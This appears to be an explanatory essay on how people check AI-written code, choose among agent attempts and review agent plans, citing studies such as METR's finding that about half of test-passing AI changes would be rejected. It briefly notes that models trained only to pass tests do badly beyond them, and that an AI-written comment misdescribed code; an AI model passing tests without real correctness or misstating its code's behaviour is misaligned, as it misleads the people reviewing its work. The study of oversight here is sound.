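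If a person answers a question about a test incorrectly, the tool can discard the right program. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, half of the people filling in the result wrote 3 instead of 0. Everyone who was shown the tool's answer of 0 accepted it, and on another task everyone correctly rejected two tests with wrong results. When Fakhoury and colleagues simulated a user who never makes mistakes, asking up to five questions made the tool's first-choice program right about 46 percentage points more often, averaged over four language models and two sets of problems. Real programmers would gain less, and should be able to skip a test they are unsure about.

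Showing what a program does while someone reads it can also help. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, gave 17 people two tasks, each with five suggested programs. Eight people used an editor that displayed the values calculated at each line. The other nine had to run the code and print any values they wanted to see.

People without the live display failed to judge the programs properly six times, three times by accepting a wrong program and three times by running out of time. Nobody with the display failed. The difference wasn't significant on either task alone. But one person failed both tasks, so five of the nine people without the display failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had it. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Counting people this way makes the result more encouraging,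 but it was an afterthought, so it doesn't settle the question.

In one of the failures, a comment in the program misled the participant. The program had to settle ties alphabetically, and a comment at the top stated that it did, but the code didn't. The participant gave the comment as a key reason for choosing that program. In a larger experiment, *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) found that AI-written comments significantly influenced how much of an AI's solution 173 programmers adopted, whatever their expertise. A tool could reduce this risk by hiding comments until the person has seen some test results.

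Explanations can help more when they point to something the reader can check. In *XSearch* (2026), 20 people looked for the one program among five that matched a request. Those who saw only the code were right 69.5% of the time, compared with 80% for those who also saw which lines matched each part of the request. If a part of the request has no matching line, the reader knows where to look for the fault.

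### What passing the tests leaves out

If all five programs pass their tests, the programmer still has to choose one. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows how much tests can miss. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

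The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI's changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing. Their reasons ranged from poor style to breaking other code or failing to fix the original problem. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human changes that the same projects had already adopted, so METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI's acceptance rates by 68%.

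The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't revise their work after feedback, so newer agents that can may have their work accepted more often. Even so, the result means that a programmer can infer only a limited amount from a green tick on the screen. Training models on correctness is also a limited remedy, because a model trained only to pass tests can do badly at anything the tests don't cover.

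Human reviewers also disagree and make mistakes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 bug fixes. Five developers judged each fix, and all five agreed on only 62% of them. Extra tests later exposed errors in several fixes that earlier researchers had labelled correct. When reviewers disagree, showing them an input on which two candidates behave differently would probably be more useful than adding another opinion.

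### Choosing among whole attempts by agents

An agent can work on a task for hours and produce a long record of commands, edits and results. It may make several attempts, but *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a developer applies only one, since reviewing them all takes too much work. Another AI can choose instead. In *FunDM* (2026), a language model chose among recorded attempts at 100 programming tasks, each with at least one successful attempt. Random choices would have solved about 55 of the tasks, and the model's choices solved 74. Perfect choices would have solved all 100, so the model achieved about 42% of the possible improvement over random choice.

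The selector does better with evidence than with the agent's record alone. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) compares two methods on 89 tasks with five attempts each. A model that scored the written records solved 74 tasks, and one that ranked the attempts by certificates of evidence solved 80. A perfect selector would have solved 86. The difference between the methods came entirely from 36 tasks, of which the first solved 24 and the second 30. The second method also got credit if any attempt tied for first place succeeded, which could inflate its result. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) also reports that checking each program eight times instead of once improved the final choice in all eight comparisons.

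More attempts don't help if the selector can't tell good ones from bad. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), a single attempt succeeded 22.9% of the time. When GPT-5.2 chose from ten attempts, the success rate was slightly lower.

All of these selectors were AI systems, so the results don't show how well a developer would choose with the same evidence. They do suggest dividing the work so that software tests every attempt and a person reads the best two or three. Sometimes no attempt is fully right, but several together contain the parts of a correct fix. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* describes a program that combines edits that recur across attempts. On one bug, it produced a working fix that none of the attempts contained, so a developer who could only pick one whole attempt would have missed it.

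### Reviewing a plan before it runs

A plan is harder to check than a program because carrying it out may spend money or use up something that can't be replaced. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied how much people took part in planning and execution.

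Taking part in the agent's planning and work helped people repair flawed plans and fix mistakes as they happened. It didn't help them judge when to trust the agent, possibly because its plans looked plausible even when they were wrong. Taking part was also mentally demanding and made people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, people's changes made the plan worse, so inviting everyone to edit every plan on screen could damage good plans as well as repair bad ones.

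He and colleagues varied how involved people were, not the details in the plan, so their experiment can't show which details help people catch errors. The closest evidence is from other tasks. Specific warnings helped people reject bad recommendations in Mercado and colleagues' vehicle experiment, and concrete tests helped programmers who used TiCoder. Similarly, a plan for paying a bill could show the amount, account and date before the agent acts, so that the user can check them against the bill, which they couldn't do with a step like "Complete the payment securely".

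For the fermentation plan, the engineer could ask for the expected sugar level and oxygen demand on each day, and compare them with past batches and the limits of the pump. The program could mark the steps that can't be undone, such as adding an ingredient. The engineer could then approve the routine steps together and spend most of the review time on the few that could ruin the batch.
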